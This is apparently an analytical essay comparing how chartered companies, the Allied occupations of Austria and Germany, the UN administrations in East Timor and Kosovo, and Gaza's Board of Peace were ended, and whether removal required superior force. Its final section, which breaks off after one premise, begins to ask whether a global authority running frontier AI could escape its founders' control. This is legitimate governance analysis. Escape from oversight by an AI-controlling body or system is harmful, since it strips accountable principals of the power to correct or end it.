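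On 26 October the Austrian parliament passed a constitutional law declaring permanent neutrality. The treaty does not mention neutrality, and Stourzh describes the connection between the two as historical and political, not legal. This separation suited the Western powers, which had refused to impose neutrality by treaty. It also let Austria present the decision as its own, made on the first day without an occupier. Austria interpreted its neutrality more loosely than Switzerland did, and joined the United Nations that December.

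The Soviet Union therefore had to withdraw before it received the law it had bargained for. It had some assurance, since every party in Austria's parliament had voted in June for a resolution that the country would be neutral. The Soviet troops just across the border in Hungary also gave Austria good reason to keep its word. Even so, a future parliament could have repealed the law, and the treaty gave the Soviet Union no right to return.

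### Why the Soviet Union agreed

Some explanations hold that the Soviet Union wanted to keep West Germany out of NATO. A neutral Austria free of foreign troops might have tempted West Germans to stay out in the hope of a similar deal. The Western governments took this risk seriously enough to keep neutrality out of the treaty. This motive could explain why the Soviet Union moved in February, while the agreements on West German membership still awaited ratification, but not why it signed in May, ten days after they took effect.

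Stourzh's account fits the dates better. He argues that Soviet leaders accepted that they could not stop West Germany joining NATO and tried to limit the damage. A senior Soviet diplomat told the Austrian ambassador that Austria, like Sweden, Finland, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, should be one of a row of neutral or non-aligned states between the blocs. Neutrality would keep Austria out of NATO and away from Germany. It also put a neutral belt across the Alps between NATO's forces in West Germany and Italy.

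Michael Gehler places the treaty in the first period of détente between East and West, from 1953 to 1958. Nikita Khrushchev and his colleagues wanted better relations with the West, and leaving Austria was a convincing way to show it. Détente made the withdrawal easier, but the change in West Germany's position explains the timing more precisely, because the Soviet Union had already relaxed its policy in 1953 and still refused to leave Austria in 1954.

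The Soviet zone may also have been losing its value, but that was probably not the main reason the Soviet Union agreed to leave. It had been taking oil and factory goods from the zone for nearly ten years, and it accepted less for the oil in 1955 than it had demanded in 1949. But it still insisted on 10 million tons of crude. The price for the other businesses had been $150 million since 1949, and for six years that had not been enough to secure a treaty.

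### Nobody forced anyone out

The occupying powers left Austria because each preferred a neutral Austria to one that might be divided if they stayed. Austria could not have expelled any of them, and none of them forced another out.

As Stourzh points out, dividing Austria would have pushed its western part closer to West Germany under American protection, the outcome Soviet leaders most wanted to prevent. Division would also have hurt the Western powers by leaving Vienna isolated inside Soviet-controlled territory, as West Berlin already was. The Western powers probably favored neutrality less strongly than the Soviet Union did. American officials had been slow to sign in 1949, and in the early 1950s the Western powers were equipping an armed police force in their zones that later became the core of the Austrian army. But once the Soviet Union offered to withdraw, refusing would have made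 the Western powers responsible for prolonging an occupation that almost every Austrian wanted to end.

The four powers together commanded every foreign soldier in Austria, so the occupation could not continue once they agreed to end it. The superior-force claim holds in that limited sense. But superior force did not bring the four governments to agree. The Austrians who most wanted the occupation to end had no usable force against it, and any occupier that tried to drive out another would have risked a war in Europe.

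The common deadline helped because neither side had to leave Austria to the other. Austria also had one elected government for the whole country. The reverse veto had kept that government working through nine years of disagreement among the occupying powers, and in 1955 they could all hand power to it. In Germany, by contrast, each side by then had its own German government to protect.

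## United Nations administrations in East Timor and Kosovo

Just as any of the four powers could prolong the occupation of Austria, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto a resolution. A resolution also needs nine votes in favour from the Council's fifteen members. In 1999 the Council set up governments for Kosovo and East Timor within five months of each other and gave them almost the same powers. East Timor's mission would expire unless the Council extended it, and it ended in 2002. Kosovo's mission would continue unless the Council decided to end it, and it was still there in late 2026, long after it had stopped governing.

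### All authority in one administrator

Indonesia invaded East Timor, until then a Portuguese colony, in 1975. In a UN-organized vote on 30 August 1999, 78.5 per cent of East Timorese voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia and so chose independence. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed more than a thousand people and burned most of the towns. Indonesia let in an Australian-led force in September. Indonesian officials left, and hardly anything remained of the territory's government.

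On 25 October 1999 the Security Council created the UN Transitional Administration in East Timor (UNTAET). *Security Council resolution 1272 (1999) on the situation in East Timor* empowered the mission to exercise "all legislative and executive authority, including the administration of justice", and authorized up to 8,950 troops, 200 military observers and 1,640 police. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, chose Sérgio Vieira de Mello, a Brazilian UN official, as transitional administrator.

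Vieira de Mello set out his own powers in the mission's first law, UNTAET's *Regulation No. 1999/1* (1999). He alone exercised the mission's authority. He could appoint or remove anyone in the civil administration, including judges, and a regulation needed only his approval and signature. He had to "consult and cooperate closely" with representatives of the East Timorese people, but he did not need their agreement. The regulation abolished the death penalty and struck out six Indonesian laws on security and political organizations. It also required every official to observe international human rights standards, though Vieira de Mello could dismiss any judge who held him to them.

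Unlike MacArthur in Japan, Vieira de Mello had no existing ministers to govern through. He had authority over the mission's troops, but they still belonged to their national armies, and their governments could call them home.

### Chopra's criticism and the mission's answer

Jarat Chopra, a scholar of peacekeeping, ran UNTAET's office for district administration until he resigned in early 2000. In an article that year, *The UN's Kingdom of East Timor*, he compared the UN's legal position to that of a pre-constitutional king. The same officials made the law, carried it out and controlled the courts, and the people they governed could not vote them out.

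Chopra also objected to how the mission used this power, accusing its leaders of concentrating authority in Dili, the capital, and of resisting Timorese participation to protect their own influence. One of his main examples was that they at first opposed a World Bank project to give money to elected village councils. The project later went ahead.

The mission defended itself but also admitted fault. The Security Council had made it responsible for the whole government, and it had to build courts, a police force and a tax system with too few staff. The obvious Timorese partner, the coalition that had led the resistance to Indonesia, had wide support but had not been elected, and UN officials were wary of treating it as a government before a vote. In December 1999 Vieira de Mello set up a consultative council of eleven Timorese and four UN officials. The next year he conceded to Timorese leaders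 that the mission had not involved their people as much as they were entitled to.

The lack of an election was a good reason not to hand the country to one coalition, but a poor reason to oppose councils that villagers would elect or to give so many administrative jobs to foreigners who knew neither the country nor its languages. Vieira de Mello seems to have accepted this. In July 2000 he formed a cabinet with four Timorese and four international members, and he replaced the consultative council with a larger one whose members were all Timorese. He still chose the members of both bodies and could overrule them.

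### Independence on a fixed date

UNTAET's first term ran until 31 January 2001, when the Council renewed its mandate. UNTAET's *Regulation No. 2001/10* (2001) cites the renewal resolution as reaffirming the administrator's authority. A year later the Council extended the mandate again, but only to 20 May 2002, the date Timorese leaders had chosen for independence.

By then the mission had handed over much of its work. On 30 August 2001, voters elected an 88-member assembly to write a constitution. Fretilin, the largest party of the independence movement, won 55 seats. Vieira de Mello then created an all-Timorese Council of Ministers, led by Fretilin's Mari Alkatiri, under a regulation that Timor-Leste's Ministry of Justice lists as number 28 of that year. The assembly adopted the constitution in March 2002, and in April voters chose Xanana Gusmão, the former guerrilla leader, as president.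 The assembly also became the first parliament without another election, which gave Fretilin five years in power based on a vote held to choose a constitutional assembly.

UNTAET's authority ended at independence. Its regulations stayed in force until the new state changed them, and a smaller UN mission with up to 5,000 troops stayed to help with defence and policing. Foreign troops also stayed in Japan after the occupation government ended, but in East Timor the UN forces handed over their last security duties within two years, in May 2004.

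The expiry date probably mattered less than the agreement that East Timor should become independent. The Council had recorded in Resolution 1272 that the East Timorese wanted independence, and Indonesia's highest assembly had accepted the result of the vote six days earlier. No permanent member wanted a different outcome. UN members were paying about half a billion dollars a year for the mission, so they had a reason to end it. The Timorese guerrillas did not have to drive out UNTAET's troops, and with well under two thousand fighters they could hardly have done so.

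### The crisis of 2006

The last UN peacekeeping troops left in 2005. In March 2006 the government dismissed nearly 600 soldiers, more than a third of the army, who had gone on strike over what they saw as discrimination against men from the west of the country. Soldiers, police and gangs were soon fighting in Dili. At least 37 people died and about 150,000 fled their homes. The government asked Australia, New Zealand, Malaysia and Portugal for troops and police, and Alkatiri resigned in June.

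In August the Security Council sent a new mission with up to 1,608 police. For several years its officers did much of the country's policing, but Timorese ministers and an elected parliament kept the powers that Vieira de Mello had held. The mission left at the end of 2012.

The UN had built the army and police hastily, and rivalry between them was one cause of the fighting. This could mean that the UN left too early, but a longer administration might only have postponed the crisis. Chopra's criticism points to a different mistake. If foreigners do most of the governing, local people get little practice at it, however long the foreigners stay. The crisis also did not reverse the end of UN administration in 2002, because the UN came back at the request of a government that could ask it to leave.

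### Kosovo's open-ended mandate

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, and most of its people were ethnic Albanians. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop a violent campaign against Kosovo's Albanians. Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces, and on 10 June the Security Council adopted *S/RES/1244 (1999)*, known as Resolution 1244. The UN library's record of *Resolution 1244 (1999)* lists the vote as 14 to none with one abstention, which was China's.

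The UN Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK) had much the same powers as UNTAET. UNMIK's *Regulation No. 1999/1* (1999) gave all legislative and executive authority to the Special Representative, the official the Secretary-General appointed to run the mission, and Vieira de Mello copied some of its wording for East Timor a few months later. But the soldiers in Kosovo served in KFOR, a NATO-led force separate from the UN mission. The Special Representative could coordinate with KFOR's commander but could not give him orders.

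The Council had also not agreed on what should replace the mission. Resolution 1244 provided for "substantial autonomy" for Kosovo within Yugoslavia and reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity. The mission would build up local institutions, transfer its work to them, and support a political process to decide Kosovo's future status. It would then, "in a final stage", oversee the handover to whatever institutions that process produced. Serbia could read this as a promise that Kosovo would stay in Yugoslavia, and Kosovo's Albanians as a path to independence.

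Paragraph 19 of Security Council Resolution 1244 (1999) set up the United Nations mission in Kosovo for an initial twelve months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Ending the mission therefore requires a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto.

Paragraph 19 suited Western governments in 1999 because the mission did not need yearly renewal. Russia and China had opposed the bombing, and either could have ended the mission by vetoing a renewal. In February 1999 China had vetoed the renewal of a UN force in neighbouring Macedonia, weeks after Macedonia recognized Taiwan. Nine years later paragraph 19 worked in Russia's favour, because Western governments now wanted the mission to end.

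### How the mission lost its power

The Special Representative began to share power in 2001, when he issued a constitutional framework for an elected assembly and a Kosovo government. He kept control of justice, policing and foreign relations, and he could dissolve the assembly. These powers resembled the reserved rights that the Western Allies had held in West Germany. In March 2004 Albanian crowds attacked Serbs and UN property across Kosovo, and nineteen people died. Many governments concluded that they could not leave Kosovo's status open much longer.

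In 2007 Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland whom the UN had asked to lead the talks, proposed independence for Kosovo under international supervision. Russia backed Serbia and made clear it would veto the plan, so the Security Council never voted on it. On 17 February 2008 Kosovo's leaders declared independence anyway. The United States, Britain and France recognized the new state, while Russia and China did not.

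Kosovo's new constitution took effect in June 2008 and gave UNMIK no part in government. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon did not expect the Security Council to pass a resolution changing the mission, so he shrank it on his own authority. In December a European Union mission took over much of its work with the police and courts. By mid-2009 Ban had cut UNMIK from several thousand staff to about 500.

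Russia complained that such a change needed the Council's approval. It could use its veto to keep UNMIK's mandate in force, but it had no way to make UNMIK govern again. Kosovo's ministries and most of its police now answered to the elected government. Most of the countries with troops in KFOR had recognized that government and would not use force to restore UN rule.

Serbia then persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice whether the declaration of independence was lawful. In July 2010 the Court advised, by ten votes to four, that the declaration had not violated international law. According to the Wikipedia article *UN Security Council Resolution 1244*, the Court reasoned that the people who made the declaration had acted as representatives of the people of Kosovo, so the rules for institutions created by UNMIK did not bind them. The Court did not decide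 whether Kosovo was a state.

The judges also found that Resolution 1244 was still in force on the day of the declaration, because it had no termination clause and the Security Council had not repealed it. The opinion therefore helped both sides. Britain still cites it when urging other countries to recognize Kosovo, and Serbia can still point to a resolution that reaffirms Yugoslavia's territorial integrity.

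### Officials whom nobody in Kosovo could sue

The UN administrators answered to the Secretary-General and the Security Council, and hardly at all to the people they governed. The Secretary-General could dismiss a Special Representative, much as Truman dismissed MacArthur, but the successor had the same powers. In August 2000 UNMIK issued a regulation that gave its own staff and KFOR personnel immunity from Kosovo's courts. In 2000 and 2001 the Special Representative used executive orders to keep several suspects in detention after judges had ordered their release.

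UNMIK created an ombudsperson in 2000 to hear complaints about the administration. The ombudsperson could investigate and make recommendations to the administration but could not force it to act. In 2002 the first ombudsperson, the Polish human rights lawyer Marek Nowicki, reported that UNMIK was neither organized on democratic principles nor run according to the rule of law. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear two complaints from Kosovo about KFOR and UNMIK, ruling that the acts were attributable to the UN, over which it had no jurisdiction.

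In 2006 UNMIK set up a Human Rights Advisory Panel, which could review the mission's conduct but could not enforce its findings. One case was brought by Roma families who had lost their homes in 1999 and then lived for years in UN camps on land contaminated with lead. In 2016 the panel found that UNMIK had violated their rights and recommended compensation. The UN instead opened a voluntary trust fund for community projects and paid the families no individual compensation.

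Immunity protects a mission from hostile local courts, a serious concern just after a war. But immunity should have become harder to justify as Kosovo's courts and police grew, and the UN never offered the people it governed another body that could order it to pay.

### The mission in late 2026

UNMIK now mostly monitors, reports and encourages cooperation between communities. The Secretary-General's April 2026 report lists security, stability and human rights among the mission's priorities (UN, 2026). In the mid-2020s UNMIK had roughly 350 staff and an annual budget of just over $40 million. Britain's statement to the Council in April 2026, the FCDO's *We continue to call on Kosovo and Serbia to resolve outstanding disagreements*, mentions a proposal to cut the budget by 8.6 per cent.

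The United States wants to close UNMIK. In October 2025 it called UNMIK a "bloated peacekeeping mission without peacekeepers", according to Security Council Report (2026), an independent organization that follows the Council's work. The American representative also said that 81 per cent of the budget went on staff and that other agencies should take over the mission's work, according to Dnevnik's *SAD pozivaju na gašenje*. In April 2026 another American representative, Tammy Bruce, asked the countries that pay for the mission to reconsider their support, according to Telegrafi's *SHBA kërkon mbylljen e UNMIK-ut në Kosovë*. China replied that UNMIK should continue under Resolution 1244.

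Other governments hold positions in between. Britain and Denmark want a strategic review, while France supports savings but is more cautious. Kosovo's foreign minister, Glauk Konjufca, asked in April for the mission to become a mechanism to help Kosovo join the UN, according to Telegrafi's *Fjalimi i plotë i Konjufcës në KS të OKB-së*.

The Council discussed Kosovo again on 20 October 2026. Yeni Şafak's *UN envoy warns of Kosovo tensions but welcomes end to deadlock* reports that Serbia's foreign minister called UNMIK essential because its staff listen to people whose experiences otherwise get little attention. Serbs in the north have had reason to want that attention. The Secretary-General's latest report, summarized in Albeu's *Security Council discusses Kosovo in New York today* (2026), describes disputes there over demolitions, evictions and police conduct, although security in Kosovo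 was generally stable. Konjufca called the report selective and said part of it relied on Serbian propaganda, according to Zëri's *Seanca e Këshillit të Sigurimit për Kosovën* (2026).

Joksimović (2026) concludes in *Nešto se menja*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that UNMIK is staying despite American and British attempts to suspend it. The article probably overstates the British position, since Britain had publicly asked for a review in April, but the mission did survive the meeting.

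American diplomats may make more progress through UNMIK's budget, which the General Assembly approves and no country can veto. A two-thirds majority could shrink the mission to a handful of officials, and the United States could withhold its own contribution, the largest of any member. Either step would leave the mandate legally in force. However, Serbia has many supporters in the Assembly, and the mission costs little enough that most governments have no pressing reason to fight over it.

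### What happens if the Council does nothing

Extending the mission in East Timor required nine Security Council votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, whereas the mission in Kosovo continues unless the Council votes under the same rule to end it.

| | Mandate that expires | Mandate that continues |
|---|---|---|
| If the Council does nothing | The mission ends | The mission stays |
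| One permanent member, acting alone | Can end it when the term runs out | Can keep it indefinitely |
| Seven members who withhold their votes | Can end it when the term runs out | Can keep it indefinitely |
| Cases | East Timor, Cyprus | Kosovo |

Security Council Report notes that Kosovo's mandate is the only open-ended one among the UN peace operations that the Council routinely handles. Most missions need renewal, and the Council usually grants it. It sent peacekeepers to Cyprus in 1964 for an initial three months, and in January 2026 it extended their mandate for another year by 13 votes to none, with two abstentions (UN, 2026). An expiry date forces a decision, but decision-makers may still prefer to leave things as they are, as the States General did with the Dutch East India Company.

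When a permanent member uses an expiry date to end a mission, its reasons may have little to do with whether the mission is still useful. China blocked the renewal of the UN force in Macedonia during a quarrel with the country over Taiwan. Two years after the force left, fighting broke out between the Macedonian government and Albanian rebels, though nobody can say whether the force would have prevented it. In June 2009 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN observer mission in Georgia, ten months after going to war with Georgia and recognizing the breakaway region where the observers worked.

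If Kosovo's mandate had needed renewal in June 2000, Russia could have demanded concessions or ended it. Ending it would have removed the UN's authority to govern while Kosovo still had no elected government, along with KFOR's authorization from the Council. The open-ended mandate prevented this, but it also let one permanent member block the mission's closure after most of its work was done, much as deadlock among the four powers preserved their rights in Germany.

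UNMIK's continued existence has done only modest harm because it had no army of its own. Once Kosovo had its own institutions and KFOR would not act against them, the mission posed no threat to those who wanted it gone. A body with the same mandate and its own obedient troops could have gone on governing lawfully, because Russia could veto any resolution to end the mandate.

### The Board of Peace for Gaza

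The Security Council returned to this kind of government in November 2025, after a ceasefire in the war between Israel and Hamas. In *Resolution 2803 (2025)*, it welcomed the Board of Peace as a "transitional administration" for Gaza. The Board, chaired by President Donald Trump, is not a UN body. It can supervise a committee of Palestinian technocrats who run daily services, and coordinate reconstruction and its funding. Its role lasts until the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, has "satisfactorily completed" a programme of reforms. The resolution does not specify who will judge whether the reforms are satisfactory.

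The Council authorized the Board and the foreign troops in Gaza until 31 December 2027, "subject to further action by the Council". The United States could veto any attempt to end the authorization early, and Russia, China, Britain or France could veto an extension. Russia and China abstained in 2025, so the Board cannot count on their votes.

The troops belong to an International Stabilization Force, which can use "all necessary measures". Participating countries supply its soldiers. It operates under the Board's strategic guidance and a unified command "acceptable to the BoP". In January 2026 the White House named an American general, Jasper Jeffers, to command it. The force depends on voluntary contributions, so governments can weaken it by withholding money or troops. Its mandate can be renewed only in full cooperation with Egypt and Israel.

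The Board's charter has a separate rule for ending the Board. Magid (2026), in *Full text*, published the version that the United States sent to governments with their invitations. Just Security's *Expert Q&A on the Charter of the Board of Peace* (2026) notes that the White House announced Trump's ratification on 22 January without releasing a text. Under the published version, the Board dissolves whenever the chairman thinks it appropriate. It also dissolves at the end of every odd-numbered year unless the chairman renews it by 21 November. The first renewal deadline falls forty days before the Council's authorization runs out. Member states have no vote on either decision.

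The members cannot replace the chairman either. The charter names Trump personally, not the president of the United States, so he could remain chairman after leaving office. He leaves the post only if he resigns or if the Board's executive board unanimously finds him incapable. He picks and can dismiss that board's members, and he designates his own successor. Every member state would have to agree to change these rules, and the chairman would have to confirm the change. A dissatisfied member can leave at once, but the Board would continue without it.

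Vieira de Mello had broad powers over East Timor, but the Secretary-General could have dismissed him at any time. Nobody can dismiss the Board's chairman. The Council has asked only for a written report every six months.

The charter does not mention Gaza, and the Board's stated purpose is to promote peace in any area affected by conflict. Moitra (2026), in *The Charter of the Board of Peace*, objects that this goes well beyond what the Council authorized. The purpose is also broad enough that the Board could outlive its mandate. If the Council does not extend the authorization, the Board will lose that legal basis for governing Gaza, but its chairman can keep it going and look for work elsewhere. Whether the soldiers leave Gaza will depend on the governments that sent them.

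## Did removal depend on superior force?

The table gives short answers to the six opening questions for the eleven bodies that stopped governing. Each date is the year the body did so, and the entries on force describe the situation shortly before then.

| Body | Who could lawfully end it | Who had more usable force | Who paid | Whom its armed personnel obeyed | Trigger | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
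| Dutch East India Company (1796) | The Dutch state | The state at home, company officials in Java | Trade, then public loans | Company officials in Asia | Insolvency and revolution | The old government in Batavia, and the debts |
| East India Company (1858) | Parliament | The Crown | Indian taxpayers | The company, except in several mutinies | The rebellion of 1857 | Its army, its debts and a dividend |
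| Hudson's Bay Company (1870) | Parliament and the Crown | Britain and Canada | The fur trade | It had almost none | Canada wanted the prairies | Trade and land |
| East Africa Company (1895) | The Crown | The Crown | Shareholders | The company, though some had left for the Crown | Lack of money, and Britain's need for a route to Uganda | Loans owed to it |
| Royal Niger Company (1900) | The Crown | The Crown | Trade | The company | French expansion | Trade and mining royalties |
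| British South Africa Company (1923–24) | The Crown, on set dates | The Crown | Shareholders and local taxes | A Crown commander from 1896 | The land ruling and the settlers' vote | Minerals, land and railways |
| Occupation of Japan (1952) | The United States and other Allies, by treaty | The United States | Japan and the United States | The American government | Fear of losing Japanese goodwill | American bases, and rule over Okinawa |
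| Four-power rights in Germany (1991) | The four powers together | None could safely expel the others | The occupiers and Germany | Four separate governments | The collapse of East Germany | Arms limits, and Soviet troops until 1994 |
| Occupation of Austria (1955) | The four powers together | None could safely expel the others | The occupiers and Austria | Four separate governments | A Soviet offer | Neutrality, arms limits and oil deliveries |
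| UN government of East Timor (2002) | The Security Council, or one veto at renewal | The states that supplied troops | UN members | Their own governments, through the mission | An agreed independence date | UN laws and a smaller mission |
| UN government of Kosovo (2008) | The Security Council, if nobody vetoed | The NATO states with troops there | UN members | NATO governments | The declaration of independence | The mission and its mandate |

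### Is superior force necessary?

The British companies fit the claim that only a stronger party can remove a body that governs by force. When the Crown took over from each of the five, it could have beaten the company's troops or cut off their supplies. The Mughal emperor also had a legal claim to the East India Company's obedience in Bengal, but he had no soldiers to enforce it, and the company outlasted his dynasty. Military strength was not the only difference between the two cases, since Parliament could also act against the company's directors and property in London.

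Java is the best counterexample to the idea that removal depended on superior force. In 1808 the Dutch East India Company's old officials there gave way to Herman Willem Daendels, who had a royal commission but no army. The troops in Java accepted his orders because of that commission, so his legal authority gave him command of the superior force. Nobody could have counted those troops on his side beforehand. However, this is only one case, and the company's directors had lost their own posts in 1796.

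Austria is harder to classify. The stronger party ended the occupation only in the sense that the four occupying powers together commanded all the troops. The Austrians got those troops to leave by offering neutrality and oil. Austria is therefore evidence against the claim that people under occupation need superior force to end it.

Germany also got the Soviet troops to leave without an army that could have driven them out, because it could offer money instead. Neither side was prepared to fight, so we cannot say which was stronger in the relevant sense.

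The occupations are also weak evidence because the occupation authorities had no troops of their own. The Allied Control Council in Germany and the Allied Council in Austria relied on the armies of their member states, and the Supreme Commander in Japan relied mostly on American soldiers. A council without troops is always weaker than the states that created it, so its removal cannot show that superior force was unnecessary. The same is true of the United Nations administrations. These cases are useful for studying how several governments agree to stop governing, but they provide very little evidence about whether those governments could overpower a body that had its own soldiers.

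Removal probably does not always require superior force. The eleven cases better fit a narrower claim, that no body able and willing to fight for its power lost it to a weaker opponent.

### Is superior force sufficient?

Company rule could end quickly where an opponent had more force on the spot and used it. The African kingdom of Dahomey expelled the Royal African Company, an English slave-trading company, from its fort at Whydah in 1727. In 1802 Tlingit warriors destroyed an outpost of the Russian-American Company in Alaska. Both examples come from the London Review of Books. Similarly, the East India Company lost Delhi to its own mutinous soldiers for four months in 1857, starting in May.

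Parliament took eighty-five years to end the East India Company's rule, but for most of that time it did not want to end it. The Crown was just as content to leave Rhodesia to the British South Africa Company after 1896. The long delay is therefore not clear evidence against the claim that superior force is sufficient, because a principal can be strong enough to remove a body for decades and still prefer to leave it in place.

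In 1795–96, by contrast, ministers wanted to merge the company's army with the Crown's, and the Bengal officers stopped them. Britain had far more soldiers and ships in total, but because it was at war with France, it may never have had superior usable force in Bengal. The case is an imperfect test, since ministers wanted only the army and would have left the company governing, but it shows that a principal's total strength can be a misleading measure of the force it can use.

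Kosovo differs because a Security Council veto can keep the UN mission in existence, however strong the governments that want it closed. Military force cannot repeal the resolution that established the mission. But the mission no longer governs, so its survival does not refute a claim about governing power.

The Soviet ultimatum over Berlin in 1958 is a better test than any of these. The Soviet Union was far stronger around the city, yet the Western garrisons stayed for about another thirty-five years, so superior force in the ordinary sense is not sufficient for removal. A defender of the claim that it is sufficient can fairly reply that the risk of nuclear war made the Soviet advantage unusable, but this makes the claim much less useful. If force counts as usable only when its holder is willing to bear the consequences of using it, superior force is sufficient almost by definition, and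 the hard part is predicting that willingness.

### Other explanations

Insolvency explains the end of two of the six companies well, the Dutch East India Company and the Imperial British East Africa Company. The Dutch West India Company, a smaller Atlantic company, also failed financially, and the state took its territories when it closed in 1792, according to Phillips and Sharman. But the Niger Company was paying dividends, and the East India Company had India's tax revenue. Insolvency is also hard to separate from force, because a war with Britain wiped out the Dutch East India Company's capital.

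The willingness of soldiers and officials to change employers explains more than superior force does. Bengal officers resisted a merger in 1795 that threatened their promotion and allowances, but accepted a transfer in 1858 that protected both. The better terms don't fully explain the change, because there were also far more royal troops in India by 1858. Willingness to change employers also partly overlaps with superior force, since soldiers who will serve the principal add to the force it can use.

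The Dutch company's shareholders seem to have received no compensation, so removal did not require it. Payment probably mattered most in Germany, where the Soviet Union had an army and a legal right to withhold its signature.

Each company ruled under a charter from outside the territory, and the occupation councils depended on agreements between states. These legal titles existed long before the removals, so they cannot explain the timing. They did help settle whom soldiers and officials should obey once a principal had acted, which is why Harry Truman could replace Douglas MacArthur in a day. But a legal title matters most when the people with weapons already respect its source. A title was not enough for the Mughal emperor, and Russia can keep the Kosovo mission's mandate in force without restoring the mission's power.

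Rivalry among principals usually caused delay. It prolonged the occupations of Germany and Austria and has kept the Kosovo mission going. In Austria, though, it eventually hastened the end of the occupation, when both sides came to prefer a neutral country to a divided one. Competition from other states also pushed principals to act, as French expansion did on the Niger.

The governed could start a removal but rarely finished it. The rebellion of 1857 gave British ministers the opportunity to end the East India Company's rule, and the Red River settlers forced Canada to negotiate. But the Ndebele and Shona risings of 1896 did not remove the British South Africa Company. Kosovo's elected government did replace UN rule, with help from friendly governments that already had troops there.

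### Phillips and Sharman on the end of the companies

In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), Phillips and Sharman argue that companies with governing powers lost their usefulness and legitimacy as European states grew stronger and people came to see government and business as separate. Their article of the same year explains the process in more detail. From the mid-eighteenth century, wars between European states spread across the world, and the Asian empires that had sheltered the companies weakened. The companies built larger armies and conquered territory, but governing it came to cost more than it brought in. During the nineteenth century, states became better at ruling distant territories themselves. They recruited salaried officials by competitive examination, which made agents overseas easier to control. They also suppressed piracy, so merchants had less need of a company with its own warships.

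On this account, states became able to replace the companies as well as defeat them. A government that can defeat a company but cannot run the company's provinces has good reason to leave it in place. Parliament was roughly in that position in 1773, when it rescued the East India Company and left it in charge of Bengal.

The book also gives separate causes for individual companies, according to Blumlo's (2022) review in *World History Connected*. The Dutch company suffered from a declining spice trade, military spending and foreign competition. Changing ideas about public power and private trade doomed the British company's monopoly, and the threat of American settlers persuaded the Hudson's Bay Company to sell. A review in Connections, an online history journal, adds that war costs made the East India Company dependent on Parliament for money, which gave members a reason to supervise it.

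Changing ideas are the weakest part of this explanation. In the 1880s, European governments chartered new companies to rule colonies, decades after critics had supposedly discredited the practice. Phillips and Sharman themselves write that the trends they describe did not make such companies "normatively unthinkable", only unworkable in practice. But governments had learned from the older companies, and according to Connections they were no longer willing to share the powers of war, rule and diplomacy. Ministers therefore kept the three British companies chartered in the 1880s weak from the start, which is partly why they were easier to remove.

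### What Edelstein measured

In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein (2004) asked why some military occupations succeed. He counted an occupation as a success if it secured the occupier's long-term interests well enough to justify the cost. Of the twenty-four occupations since 1815 in his totals, which exclude four that were still under way, seven succeeded, four had mixed results and thirteen failed. Six of the seven successes began around the end of the Second World War.

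Edelstein found that occupations did best when the population believed it needed the occupier's help, when both sides feared the same outside enemy, and when the occupier could convince people that it would leave. The common enemy made the biggest difference. Of the seven occupations that had one, six succeeded and one had mixed results. Only one of the other seventeen succeeded. But there were few cases, and nearly all the successes also dated from the early Cold War, so it is hard to know how far the pattern would hold elsewhere.

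None of these results shows whether anyone could have removed the occupier. Austria appears twice in the study, once as a Soviet failure and once as a Western success, although all four armies left under the same treaty. Edelstein lists each occupier's troop numbers as a rough measure of cost but does not compare them with the size of the opposing forces.

Edelstein's list still helps test the superior-force claim because it includes strong armies that withdrew from weaker opponents. Israel left Lebanon in 2000 after eighteen years, while militias were still attacking its forces. Britain's occupation of Iraq ended in 1932, which Edelstein attributes to widespread popular opposition. The opponents in both countries didn't have to become the stronger side; they only had to make staying more trouble than the occupier thought it was worth. These withdrawals count against even the weaker claim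 that fits the eleven main cases, unless we again treat an occupier's loss of patience as a loss of force.

Occupations that needed few troops could last a long time. Britain kept fewer than 10,000 troops in Egypt after the first years. It declared its intention to leave nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907, by one count that Edelstein cites, but did not leave until 1954. The United States stayed in Haiti for nineteen years with about 2,000 troops. Edelstein notes that an occupier in firm control may face no penalty for missing its own deadline. The governed can also bear the expense, as in Japan, which paid twice as much towards its occupation as it received in American aid.

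### Limits of the sample

The eleven cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. Britain was the principal of five companies, the same four powers occupied Germany and Austria, and the Security Council created both UN administrations. Adding the Dutch state and the United States gives only five principals or groups of principals. Some principals also copied their own earlier arrangements, so a method that worked twice may have worked for the same reason both times.

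The cases are also mostly ones in which the body lost. According to the London Review of Books, Phillips and Sharman call their book "a comparative study of the failure of company-states". Edelstein counts only occupiers who meant to leave from the beginning, so he excludes annexations, most colonies and Soviet control of eastern Europe. He also excludes UN administrations. His later book, *Occupational Hazards* (2011), extends the list to twenty-six cases but still covers only occupiers with no long-term claim to the territory. Leaving out rulers who intended to stay will make foreign rule look easier to end than it is.

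Such samples tend to omit armed servants who defeated their masters, because we remember the winners as governments. In 1250 the Mamluks, slave soldiers of the sultans of Egypt, overthrew the ruling dynasty and took power. Francesco Sforza, a mercenary commander hired by Milan, made himself its duke in 1450. If the East India Company's officers had set up their own state in Bengal, historians would probably study it as a country rather than as a company that Parliament failed to remove.

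From the beginning, nearly all the principals were also stronger than the bodies they created, at least at home. The Dutch and English companies could outfight their home governments in parts of Asia, but their directors, shareholders and savings were in Amsterdam and London. The governments could therefore pressure the companies without sending soldiers to Asia.

At most, the evidence shows that a principal with superior force could usually remove a body once the principal had decided to, had a replacement ready, and could count on the body's soldiers and officials to accept the change. Having superior force did not lead principals to decide on removal, and a few removals happened without superior force. None of the eleven cases involved a body with its own obedient army, its own income and no need of its principal. The closest were the Bengal officers of 1795–96 and the Dutch company's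 old government in Java, and neither principal got its way quickly.

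## Would an authority that controls advanced AI be removable?

States could probably remove a global authority that only inspected AI systems, because it would depend on them for money, access and any force it needed. An authority that ran the world's only frontier AI project is a harder case, because it might gain all the powers that the governments that set up earlier bodies kept for themselves. Its founding states could then lose the means to end it. No global body had either kind of power in October 2026, so the arguments on both sides are about hypothetical institutions.

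### The argument for doubt

The case that such an authority could stay against its founders' will has four premises:

1. States could remove earlier bodies because outsiders held more usable force than the bodies did, or supplied their soldiers, money and territory.
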